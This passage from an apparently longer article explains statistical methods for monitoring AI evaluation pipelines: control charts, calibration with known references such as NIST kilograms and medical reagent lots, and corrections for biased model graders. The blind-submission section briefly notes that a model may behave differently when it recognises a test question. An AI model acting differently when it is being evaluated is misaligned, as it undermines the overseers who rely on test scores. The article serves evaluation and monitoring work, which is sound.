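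Their remedy is to draw many artificial samples from the starting readings, recalculate the chart for each, and see how much the required alarm limit varies. The team then widens the limit enough for about 90% of charts to reach the planned run length. In the simulations, this only slightly delayed the detection of real shifts. The textbook applies the method to an EWMA chart with 100 starting readings. The method raises the limit multiplier L from 2.94 to 3.38, and the chart still detects a 1σ shift at the ninth reading.

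Two studies of more specialised charts recommend a starting period of at least 100 samples. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) finds that, on charts for the spread of readings, very early false alarms are more likely with smaller starting samples. Tran simulated 25, 50 and 100 starting samples for a chart with a planned average of 30 inspections. With 25 starting samples, about one chart in twenty averaged fewer than 25 inspections. For a nightly AI test, collecting 100 samples would take more than three months, and few teams are likely to go that long without changing the model, harness or grader.

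Faults during the starting period do more damage. Alakent and Mutlu (2016), in *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts*, studied charts that monitor the spread of readings. They gave each starting observation a 20% chance of coming from a distribution with up to four times the normal standard deviation. The charts were designed to average 370 samples between false alarms on a healthy process. At the worst contamination, a false alarm came about every 78 samples, and the chart took 481 samples to flag a process whose spread had risen by 40%. The contamination inflated the estimate of σ, which raised both control limits. Healthy samples then often fell below the lower limit, and faulty samples were less likely to exceed the upper one.

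Estimates that resist outliers, such as those based on medians, reduced the delay from 481 samples to about 288. When the contamination was confined to a fifth of the starting samples, the best estimator reduced the delay from 471 samples to 66. But even a median gives a good estimate only if most of the starting data are sound. If an offset is present throughout, the mean and median both include it, so it becomes part of the target however long the starting period is.

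A fault that begins halfway through the starting period shifts the target by only part of the fault's size. Suppose the weekly test's 8-point drop begins then and continues. The target is 4 points too low, so later scores are only 4 points below it. If the team calculates σ from all the starting scores, the step also inflates σ from 2 to about 4.5 points. The Shewhart limits are then more than 13 points from the target, so that chart will almost never raise an alarm, and the CUSUM will take about 13 readings to raise one. Calculating σ from the differences between successive readings avoids most of the inflation, because the step affects only one difference.

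Sometimes there is no clean baseline period. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) followed language models through 100-turn dialogues that required tracking things such as a budget or an inventory. When the models could see the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. The main monitors used a twenty-turn average, so their first value already included the drop. Şenol tried five detectors, including CUSUM and EWMA, and none gave a reliable early warning across models. In a single dialogue, the monitors had a good chance of detecting a drop only if it was very large.

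Software can also change the target without making this obvious. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers call the CUSUM the Page-Hinkley test and set its target differently. Many implementations use the average of all readings so far as the target, so the baseline moves as new readings arrive.

The target can also come from outside the readings. A laboratory that repeatedly weighs a certified one-kilogram weight can use the certified value as the target, and a constant offset will then trigger an alarm like any other shift.

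### A nightly pass rate

Suppose a team gives its model 500 new questions every night, and the long-run pass rate is 72%. As in the earlier 500-question example, the standard deviation (σ) of the nightly pass rate is about 2 points, so a 3-point drop is about 1.5σ.

The lower Shewhart limit is 66%. After the drop, each night's score has about a 6.7% chance of falling below it, so the Shewhart chart takes an average of 15 nights to detect the drop. The CUSUM takes about six, according to JMP's figures, and the EWMA chart takes about as long as the CUSUM. Testing 2,000 questions a night would cost four times as much, but it would halve the noise and turn the drop into a 3σ shift, which the Shewhart chart would detect in two nights and the CUSUM in two or three.

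Repeating the same 500 questions every night can reduce the noise without extra cost, because only the variation in the model's answers remains. If the model passes question i with probability p_i, the variance of the score is

[p_1(1 − p_1) + … + p_500(1 − p_500)] / 500²

A question that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum. Suppose the model always passes 320 of the questions, always fails 100, and passes each of the other 80 half the time. The average is still 72%, but the standard deviation is √(80 × 0.25) / 500, or 0.9 points. The 3-point drop is now 3.4σ. The Shewhart chart detects it in 1.6 nights on average, and the CUSUM in a little over two.

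The team must calculate σ from repeated runs of these questions. If it kept the 2-point σ, the Shewhart limit would stay at 66%. After the drop to 69%, the less noisy scores would fall below that limit less than once in 2,000 nights, so the chart would be far worse at detecting the drop than it was with the noisier test. The CUSUM would still detect it in only five or six nights, because it adds up the drop across nights even when no single score is unusual.

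Repeating the same 500 questions also lets evaluators compare results on each question. Suppose a change to the answer-extraction code breaks 15 of the 320 questions that the model always passed, lowering the score by 3 points. A list of new failures will show those 15 after one night and may well point to the cause. However, the score then describes only the 500 repeated questions, and it can rise if their answers leak.

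### False alarms in practice

A team without a control chart might test every night whether the score differs from the target at the 5% significance level. Even with no fault, this test gives a false alarm about once every 20 nights, and the chance of at least one in 30 nights is 79%. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of monitoring with model graders, warns that a fixed-level test loses its error guarantee when a team reruns it at every step. It recommends "anytime-valid" tests, which keep their guarantee however often the team looks. Control charts limit false alarms by setting the average time between them.

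*ARL by Monte Carlo simulation*, the documentation of a control-chart package, warns that that average of 370 makes false alarms look rarer than they are when readings depend on one another. In a nightly test, a provider that is overloaded for several days could lower every score in that period. If 30% of each night's random error carries over to the next night, an average over many nights has a standard deviation about 1.36 times as large as it would with independent errors. For a CUSUM, this has roughly the same effect as lowering both k and h by a quarter, and false alarms become several times as frequent.

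Errors can also depend on one another within a night. If one timeout makes fifty questions fail together, the score will vary more than the formula for independent questions predicts. The team can check for this by comparing the formula's σ with how much scores actually varied between past nights, provided those nights were free of lasting faults.

Charting many metrics also multiplies false alarms. With 50 independent metrics, each on a CUSUM that averages 465 nights between false alarms, one comes about every nine nights. To restore the 465-night average across the whole set, the team would have to raise h from 5 to about 8.9, by a standard approximation. Each chart would then take about 18 nights to detect a 1σ shift instead of 10. Real metrics often move together, so the exact delay varies, but for the same false alarm rate, charting a few important metrics detects shifts faster than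 charting everything.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. Such a chart could reveal a change that the judge's own scores hide, but the paper reports no trial of the method. Disagreement could rise because of a change in the judge, the clinical system or the mix of patients, so an alarm should lead to a review of all three. According to the paper, simply switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs is inadvisable because it could remove a safeguard.

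## Measuring something whose value is already known

A team can find a constant offset by measuring something whose true value it already knows, which is a form of calibration. The team measures this reference several times and subtracts the known value from each reading. If the average difference is further from zero than noise can explain, the measurements are biased.

### How many runs it takes

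Becker, Christensen and colleagues (1992), in *Use of NIST Standard Reference Materials for Decisions on Performance*, give the example of a laboratory that measures silicon in Buffalo River Sediment, a reference material certified to contain 29.08% silicon. The laboratory's readings average 27.32%, with a standard deviation of 2.64 points, so the estimated bias is −1.76 points. With five readings, the average would have to be more than 3.28 points off to be significant at the 5% level, so the laboratory would not detect a bias. If 25 readings gave the same average and standard deviation, the threshold would fall to 1.09 points and the laboratory would detect the bias. Failing to detect a bias with five readings is therefore weak evidence that a method is unbiased.

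To choose the number of runs in advance, a team has to decide on δ, the smallest offset worth finding. It also needs σ, the standard deviation of the noise between runs. The number of runs is then

n = ((z_(1−α/2) + z_(1−β)) σ / δ)²

Here α is the highest chance of a false alarm that the team will accept, and 1 − β, the power, is the chance of detecting an offset of size δ. Each z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. For 5% significance and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84.

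The formula follows from the standard error of the average, which is σ/√n. The test raises an alarm when the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the real offset is δ, 80% of averages will be above a point 0.84 standard errors below δ. That point is at the alarm limit when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

With noise of 2 points and an offset of 1 point, n = (2.80 × 2 / 1)² = 31.4, so the team needs 32 runs. Gregory (2019), in *Some large-sample tests and sample size calculations*, uses the same numbers for bottles labelled 500 ml, with a standard deviation of 2 ml and a shortfall of 1 ml. Gregory needs only 25 bottles because the test is only for underfilling. An AI score can be too high or too low, so the team must split the test's 5% false-alarm risk between the two directions, which requires more runs.

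| Offset to detect (noise of 2 points) | Runs for 80% power | Runs for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 8 | 13 |
| 1 point | 32 | 52 |
| 0.5 points | 126 | 208 |

Detecting an offset half as large takes four times as many runs. If the team has to estimate the noise from the calibration runs, Becker and colleagues advise adding about two runs at this significance level. Large offsets take few runs to find. The 8-point offset from the earlier example is four times the noise, so a single run on a reference would reveal it about 98% of the time.

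### Uncertainty in the reference

The certificate for the river sediment gives the silicon content as 29.08 ± 0.13%. Any error in that value is the same in every calibration, so more readings don't average it away. Becker and colleagues therefore treat the uncertainty, U, as a possible fixed offset. They raise the alarm limit by U, so that an error in the certificate does not cause a false alarm. The certificate could also be wrong in the direction that conceals the laboratory's bias, which costs another U. At 80% power, the smallest offset that the test can reliably detect becomes

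2.80 σ/√n + 2U

For the sediment, 2U is 0.26 points, so a laboratory could not detect a bias of 0.22 points with any number of readings. It would need a better reference.

Another method treats both uncertainties as random and combines them. Goes (2023), in *Interpretation of measurement results on CETEM certified reference materials*, applies it to bauxite with a certified alumina content of 59.33 ± 0.53%. Measurements on six days average 59.62%, a difference of 0.29 points. The standard uncertainty is 0.118 points for the measured average and 0.265 for the certified value, which combine to √(0.118² + 0.265²) = 0.29. Doubling this gives a limit of 0.58 points, so Goes finds no significant bias. Under the fixed-offset method, the limit would be about 0.83 points. Combining the uncertainties makes the test more sensitive, but the limit is too low if most of the certificate's uncertainty comes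 from systematic error.

An old test score used as a reference has its own random error. Suppose a team ran a model 32 times last spring and runs it another 32 times now. Both averages are equally noisy, so their difference has √2 times the standard error of either. To detect a 1-point change with 80% power, the team would need 63 runs from spring and 63 now.

### A shift in the kilogram

Laboratories also repeatedly measure a stable object or quantity, called a check standard, to find out whether a process has changed since its last calibration. A well-documented example comes from NIST, which made many of its kilogram measurements between 1975 and 1989 on a single instrument, balance #12.

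Each calibration compared four one-kilogram loads: two reference kilograms, a test weight and a set of smaller weights that added up to a kilogram. The known average of the two references fixed the scale. The four loads left no place for a separate check standard, so NIST instead checked the difference between the two references, estimated anew in each calibration. That difference should stay the same apart from noise.

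The 117 calibrations from 1975 to 1985 gave a baseline and a standard deviation of 0.03065 milligrams, about three parts in a hundred million of a kilogram. NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability* plots the later calibrations on two charts, both with limits at three standard deviations. Only a few points fell outside the limits on the Shewhart chart, and staff discarded and repeated those calibrations. On the moving-average (EWMA) chart, the same data exceeded the limits many times from about mid-1986. The average had shifted by roughly one standard deviation.

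The run lengths in the previous section may explain why the charts differed so much. At NIST's rate of about twelve of these calibrations a year, a Shewhart chart would take nearly four years on average to give its first alarm after a 1σ shift, and a typical EWMA chart about eleven months. Repeating a calibration after an alarm is sensible, but it can make a small shift look like a chance outlier, because after a 1σ shift the repeat has about a 98% chance of falling within the Shewhart limits.

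Even a change of 0.03 milligrams matters, because NIST calculates the uncertainty of its calibrations partly from these control limits. An unnoticed shift would have made its stated uncertainties wrong as well. The change was obvious when NIST recalculated the limits from the data after 1985.

NIST suggests that one of the reference standards may have been damaged or changed in value, but does not establish the cause. Its *How are bias and variability controlled?* lists three possible explanations for a lasting change in a check standard: a change in the reference standards, the check standard itself, or the procedure. The kilogram chart could not show which had occurred. It also could not have detected both references gaining the same amount of dirt, because their difference would have stayed the same.

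A separate chart of the balance's precision showed only two violations up to May 1988, but more and more points were approaching the limit. NIST took this as a sign of gradual wear and decided to replace the balance for its most accurate work. In both charts, the pattern over several years was more informative than the individual alarms.

### New reagents in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories use check standards every day. Before they trust a run of patient samples, they measure control materials and compare the results with the expected values. This works only if a fault affects the control materials the same way it affects the patient samples.

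In *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe an error that quality control missed at their hospital laboratory in Nanjing. On 16 November 2017, staff noticed that several patients' creatinine results did not match their symptoms or previous results. Creatinine is a waste product that doctors measure to assess the kidneys. The control materials had passed as usual. The laboratory then discovered that it had accidentally switched to a new lot, or batch, of the chemicals used in the test without checking it first.

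Chen and colleagues measured samples from twenty patients with both reagent lots. The new lot raised the results by 34% on average, and ten of the twenty changed by more than the permitted 12%. Results for the two control materials changed by only 0.3% and 1.0%. Concentration alone can't explain the difference, because one control read 135 with the old lot and 134.6 with the new one, while a patient's sample went from 132.1 to 237.3. The reagent probably reacted differently to the other ingredients in the control materials than to those in the patient samples.

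The team swapped the test's two reagents one at a time to find the source of the error. Replacing only Reagent 1 with the new lot reproduced the error, while replacing only Reagent 2 had a negligible effect. AI teams can similarly isolate a fault by changing one stage of a pipeline at a time.

The patients' results would also have shown that something was wrong. In the previous month, the daily median had stayed between 61 and 70 micromoles per litre, but for the 360 patients measured with the new lot it was 102. The laboratory caught the problem before it issued those reports and retested everyone with the old reagent. A daily median takes very little work to calculate, but it can also change when the mix of patients changes.

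The Nanjing case is a single incident, chosen because it was severe. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* (Ambade, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of how often control materials mislead. It examined 60 reagent changes in one Indian laboratory over a year and found a significant difference between patient and control results in 16.7% of them, or about ten. Many of these differences may have been too small to affect treatment.

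Slow changes over successive lots are harder to catch. *Could your laboratory catch this error?* (Westgard, 2013) discusses a study that Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues published that year in *Clinical Chemistry* on a test for IGF-1, a growth hormone marker, at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Virginia Medical Center. The laboratories followed the usual practice of measuring a few patient samples with the old and new lots, but this failed to detect a growing error that apparently lasted for years. Mayo estimated that the error might produce 50 false positives for every 1,000 patients tested. Algeciras-Schimnich and colleagues calculated that a direct comparison would have needed hundreds of patient samples to detect the problem, which even a large laboratory would find impractical.

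In January 2013, Germany's medical-device regulator, BfArM, announced in *Corrective action for the IGF-I assay of IMMULITE* (2013) that Siemens was correcting one of its IGF-1 tests because results had shifted upwards. Comparing a suspect IGF-1 test with another manufacturer's does not easily show whether it is faulty. Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Ravinder Singh, Ph.D., and Alicia Algeciras-Schimnich, Ph.D., Comment on Hormone Measurement* (2018) explains that manufacturers may use different antibodies and calibration materials, so their results can disagree even without a fault.

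Comparing each lot only with the one before also lets small errors accumulate. If every new lot raises results by 2%, each passes a 12% limit, but after ten lots the results are 22% too high. An AI team would have the same problem if it approved each new version of its harness because the scores were close to those from the previous version. Also comparing every version with one permanent reference would reveal the accumulated change.

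### Questions whose true answer is zero

Epidemiologists often need to check an entire analysis, including the choice of patients, the coding of medical records and the statistical adjustments. They have no certified population to test it on, but they can apply it to a negative control, which is a question whose true answer is zero.

*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* cites a comparison by Schuemie and colleagues of the adverse effects of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin. Neither drug should cause ingrown nails, so the analysis is probably biased if it finds significantly more of them among patients on one of the drugs. Perhaps those patients see their doctors more often, so more of their minor complaints are recorded.

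A single negative control gives only one noisy estimate of the bias. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* explains that Schuemie and colleagues therefore proposed using many negative controls and treating the spread of their results as the distribution of the method's systematic error. *Evaluation of disability in patients exposed to fluoroquinolones*, a study of a family of antibiotics, used 45 negative controls, which were conditions that its authors believed had no causal link to the treatments they compared. They chose the conditions from published research, product labels and side-effect reports, then ran the same analysis on each one as on the outcomes they were studying.

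The resulting distribution can correct a significance test. Let b be a new estimated effect on a logarithmic scale and s its standard error. Let m be the average bias in the negative controls and d the standard deviation of that bias. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* derives a test based on

z = (b − m) / √(d² + s²)

Suppose a drug appears to raise a risk by 50%, so that b = 0.41, with s = 0.10. An ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.00003. If the negative controls have an average bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, z falls to 1.37 and the p-value rises to 0.09. More patients would reduce s but not d, so even an unlimited number would bring the p-value down only to about 0.06.

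The correction assumes that the bias in the new question comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. That can be hard to justify. For example, a heart attack usually leads to a hospital record, but many people with an ingrown nail never see a doctor. *Objective study validity diagnostics* also uses the distribution to check whether a study is valid, which seems prudent when the bias is large.

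Zero-effect cases cannot show whether an analysis measures large effects correctly. Researchers who calibrate confidence intervals therefore add positive controls, whose true effects are known and nonzero. AI evaluators similarly need cases that should pass as well as cases that should fail.

An evaluation team can create a negative control for model comparisons by entering the same model twice, once as the "old" model and once as the "new" one. The true difference is zero, so a lasting gap between the two scores would reveal a bias in the comparison, such as a longer time limit for new models. This control would not detect errors in the answer key that lower both scores equally.

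### Known answers for an AI pipeline

The medical and metrological methods suggest several checks for an AI pipeline, and each exercises different stages.

| Check | Expected result | Stages covered | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Passes every task | Task environment, harness, tests or answer key, averaging | Lenient grading; prompt and serving faults; rejection of other valid solutions |
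| Empty agent | Passes no task | Task environment, harness, tests, averaging | Faults that lower scores; acceptance of plausible wrong answers |
| Random guesser | Scores at chance | Answer extraction, grader, averaging | Most wrong keys; prompt and serving faults |
| Answers with known labels | Grader agrees with the labels | Grader, and answer extraction if included | Faults in earlier stages and in averaging |
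| Frozen model | Matches its earlier scores | Every stage that its requests pass through | Offsets present from the start; faults that affect only other models |

A reference solution is a correct answer that a script submits in place of a model. If it fails, the task may be impossible or the grader may be rejecting good work. Whoever writes the solution must not copy the answer key, because a copied solution would hide the key's errors. In the earlier example with one wrong key in ten, copied solutions would score 100%, while correct solutions from independent experts would score about 90%. A reference solution tests only one way to solve the task. It may also finish in seconds and never reach a time or memory limit that stops real agents.

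An empty agent submits nothing or leaves the computer environment unchanged. Suppose it passes 15 of 500 tasks because their tests succeed even when no one has done the work. A model that can solve 80% of those 15 tasks gains 0.6 percentage points from the fault, while one that can solve 20% gains 2.4. The fault therefore inflates the weaker model's score more and makes the two models look closer than they are.

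On a multiple-choice test with four options, an agent that guesses at random should score 25%. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard deviation of its score is about 3.1 points. Detecting a 1-point offset takes 75 runs by the sample-size formula, and these take little compute because no model is involved. But a random guess matches a wrong letter as often as the right one, so the agent would still score 25% if every entry in the answer key were wrong.

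A team can test a grader directly by giving it answers that human experts have already labeled right or wrong and comparing its marks with theirs. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, a test with 20 wrong answers has a 36% chance of revealing none of these errors. With 100 wrong answers, the chance falls to 0.6%. The wrong answers should resemble mistakes that models really make, since a grader may reject obvious nonsense and still accept a confident, well-written error. The team can also use the measured error rates to correct scores, though this has complications of its own.

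The closest equivalent of NIST's kilograms is a frozen model, which the team keeps at the same weights and settings and reruns on the same tasks. NIST recommends that high-precision laboratories measure a check standard with every set of measurements if possible, and at least once a day. It also advises treating the check standard exactly like ordinary items, so a team that normally reports the average of four runs should also average four runs of its frozen model.

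If the frozen model's score crosses a control limit, the team should rerun the model before accepting any other scores from that session. NIST's procedure is to repeat the measurement, replace the results for the items measured alongside it, and check recent readings for drift. If the process cannot be brought back under control, the last resort is to reset the baseline.

The frozen model cannot reveal an offset present since the first run, so the team also needs the checks with known answers.

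### Changed and unrepresentative references

References can change without anyone noticing. A provider may update a hosted model but keep its name, or a website that a task depends on may disappear. NIST's *SOP 9 Control Charts* (2019), a procedure for mass laboratories, calls for regular recalibration of lower-order check standards. It also warns that drift and bias become harder to monitor as the check standard's value becomes less certain. An AI team can keep the frozen model's weights on its own machines and run a second copy through the provider. If scores change only for the provider's copy, the cause is probably the serving system. If they change for both copies, the harness or the grader is a more likely cause.

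A reference may also be too different from ordinary work. According to Becker and colleagues, a reference material can almost never match a laboratory's samples exactly. In AI, a frozen model that writes short answers will never reach a length limit that cuts off a newer model's long reasoning. The frozen model's score would remain steady while the newer model's score fell, much as the control materials in Nanjing passed while the patients' results were wrong. Adding a newer frozen model from time to time helps, if the team runs the old and new ones together long enough to connect their baselines.

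Scores at the ends of the scale reveal errors in only one direction. A reference solution that scores 100% cannot score higher, so it cannot reveal a lenient grader, and an empty agent at 0% cannot reveal a fault that rejects correct answers. A script that submits correct answers to exactly 300 of 500 questions and wrong answers to the rest can reveal both kinds of error, because its score should be 60% and can move either way. The team should still compare the marks question by question, because the total would remain 60% if the grader rejected ten correct answers and accepted ten wrong ones.

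### Blind submission

People may treat a test case differently if they recognise it. A technician who knows that a sample is a check standard, and what it should read, may take extra care or repeat a reading that looks wrong. The measured bias then reflects the laboratory's most careful work rather than its everyday work. AI systems can have the same problem without anyone intending to cheat. A serving system may cache the answer to a frequently repeated prompt, so that a nightly test never reaches the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a well-known test question.

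Laboratories respond with blind submission, sending in a reference without revealing its expected value and preferably without revealing that it is a reference. NIST lists this as a way to identify bias, with a reference laboratory sending an object to a client, who measures it as a blind sample. *Measurement Assurance Programs* (Croarkin, 1985) explains how to run programmes that use such travelling objects, called transfer standards, to connect a laboratory's measurements to a national reference.

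Someone outside the team that runs an AI pipeline could mix cases with known answers into its ordinary workload. They would need to use a normal account, wording and timing, and to keep the list of cases from both the operators and the model. Sending one question 32 times would reveal the test, so the method needs many different questions. These would also need replacing over time, since a question that has appeared often enough may become recognisable.

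To check whether special treatment is a problem, the team could label a random half of a set of similar cases as tests and send the other half without the label. If the labelled cases score higher, the difference estimates how much special treatment raises scores. Detecting a difference between 80% and 75% with 80% power would take about 1,100 cases in each half.

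## Experiments on the bias of model graders

Many benchmarks use a language model to mark answers, because people are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of chat replies or mathematical solutions. A model grader can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. If it does each at a steady rate, its scores will have a systematic error. But a team that also has people mark some of the answers can estimate both rates and correct the scores.

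### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and a model that answers 60% of questions correctly. The grader passes 95% of the correct answers, which make up 57% of the total, and 20% of the wrong ones, which make up another 8%. The model's score is therefore 65%. In general,

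observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed 65%, the formula gives 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

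| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 points |
| 100% | 95% | −5 points |

The same grader inflates the scores of weak models and deflates those of strong ones. Models with true rates of 60% and 90% are 30 points apart, but their scores differ by only 22.5 points. Every gap shrinks to 75% of its true size because the grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, is 0.75. Youden's J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as correct ones.

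The error changes sign at a true rate of 80%, where false passes and false fails cancel out.

### Uncertainty in the two rates

The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Let p be the observed pass rate on n answers and t the corrected rate. Let q₁ be the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ correct answers, and q₀ the specificity, estimated from m₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

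[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from the graded answers, and the other two from uncertainty in the specificity and sensitivity. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, so a poor grader gives a very wide interval.

Suppose the grader in the example marks 500 answers and passes 65% of them, and people have labelled another 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure its error rates. The ordinary 95% interval is 65% ± 4.2 points, which excludes the true 60%. The corrected interval is 60% ± 7.8 points. Even with unlimited graded answers, the corrected interval would narrow only to ± 5.4 points, because the uncertainty in the two error rates would remain.

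Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. The ordinary confidence interval almost never contained the true rate, except near the rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

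They also show how to divide the labelling between correct and wrong answers. In the example, a roughly even split is close to ideal when the observed rate is 65%. At 87.5%, only about a fifth of the labels should go to wrong answers, because false passes then contribute little to the score.

A team with 200 human labels to spend could instead skip the grader and have people mark 200 random answers from the test. In the example, that would give a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the corrected score. With this correction, the grader is worth using only if it is accurate enough or marks many more answers. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on data from Chatbot Arena and found that human labels alone would have given a lower variance than any of them, even if the graders had marked an unlimited number of answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate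 enough to be worth using.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the grader's average error directly, without estimating the two error rates. People label a random sample of the answers, and the team subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from its score on the rest. If the grader passes 65% of the sample and people pass 60%, the team subtracts 5 points.

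A refinement, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the grader receives:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other answers − grader's pass rate on the sample)

When λ = 0, the estimate does not use the grader's marks, and when λ = 1, it is the ordinary PPI estimate. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's marks follow the human ones.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variances of these methods. The table applies its formulas to the example grader, with 200 randomly chosen answers that people have labelled and 500 others that only the grader has marked.

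| Method | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score | +5 points | 2.1 points |
| Human labels only | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | About 0 | 4.0 points |
| PPI | 0 | 3.2 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.57) | About 0 | 2.6 points |

With PPI++, the 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 347 human labels would give on their own. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the labelled answers are a random sample of those under test, PPI always has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity.

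The ranking of the two corrections can reverse if the labels come from a different model than the one being evaluated. If a team measures the grader's 5-point excess on a model with a true rate of 60%, then applies it to a new model with a true rate of 90% and an observed score of 87.5%, PPI lowers the score to 82.5%, increasing the error from 2.5 to 7.5 points. The sensitivity and specificity correction gives 90%, provided that the grader's two error rates are the same for both models.

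### Different error rates for different models

That condition often fails. Suppose the example grader's specificity is 0.80 for an old model but 0.70 for a new one, perhaps because the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive. If the new model's true rate is 60%, its observed score is 69%, and correcting it with the old specificity gives 65.3%. The unnoticed change raises the observed score by 4 points but leaves the corrected score 5.3 points too high, because the formula divides the error by J. If J were 0.3, the same 4-point error would make the corrected score 13 points too high.

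*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

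The evaluators could have anticipated the problem from the grader's J, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. It was harder to anticipate on the mathematics questions, where the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance. Their true accuracies on those questions were almost equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen.

Model graders that agree closely with people can still make systematic errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, using graders with various biases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for chance matches and equals 1 for perfect agreement. With graders whose kappa was 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect", about 37% of comparisons falsely showed a difference, instead of the intended 5%.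 Agreement measures can miss this problem because they summarise errors over all answers and don't show whether those errors favour one system.

Arawjo illustrates this with artificial data on feedback for job interview practice. A new prompt makes the feedback shorter and improves it by 1.5 points out of 25, but the grader scores longer feedback higher. On 60 practice sessions, it rates the new prompt 0.08 points lower than the old one. People label 15 randomly chosen pieces of feedback from each version, and a standard agreement measure is a reassuring 0.83. The PPI correction nevertheless changes the result to an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

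Arawjo recommends at least 30 random human labels for each system under comparison. The team must not use those labels to tune the grader's prompt, because the grader would then look more accurate on them than on other answers. A report should state the grader's exact version and prompt, how people chose and labelled the sample, and which correction the team applied. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when J is low or differs between models. Reporting only the most favourable correction would bias the result again.

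### Variation between graders

A team may also get a different score if it chooses another grader. Messing treats this as a source of variance, along with the test items and the wording of the prompt. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

item variance/N + prompt variance/V + grader variance/M + (item × grader variance)/(N × M) + smaller terms

Here N, V and M are the numbers of items, prompts and graders. The item × grader term covers disagreements that depend on the particular answer, such as one grader being unusually strict about medical advice.

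Messing estimated these terms for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI consortium MLCommons. Four models responded to 36 prompts. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, and three graders judged whether the response in each was safe. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Differences between items within the same hazard category contributed 20.8%, interactions between item and grader 16.7%, and interactions between prompt wording and grader 12.4%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%.

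About 94% of the responses were rated safe, so the disagreement was concentrated in a few borderline cases. No single grader was responsible for the result. The three grader-related terms accounted for 73% of the variance with the full panel, and for 68% to 83% when Messing removed one grader at a time.

Adding items reduces only the terms that contain N. In Messing's simulations, ordinary confidence intervals therefore contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. For example, suppose the standard deviation is 45 points between items and 3 points between graders. With one grader and 100 items, an ordinary 95% interval contains the average over all possible graders about 90% of the time. With 2,000 items, that falls to about 47%. Coverage on Chatbot Arena fell to 78% for the same reason.

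Using three graders and three prompts on AILuminate would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. On Chatbot Arena, averaging over graders and prompts raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. However, the variance model does not include interactions between graders and the models they grade, and these interactions caused the wrong rankings in Fiedler's biology example.

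### Errors that graders share

Averaging graders' scores removes their individual quirks but leaves any bias they share, which is why Messing calls for outside labels. If three graders inflate a score by 8, 5 and 2 points, their average is still 5 points too high.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine graders from seven model families had in common. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, each grader decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of graders, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. The effective number of independent graders is then

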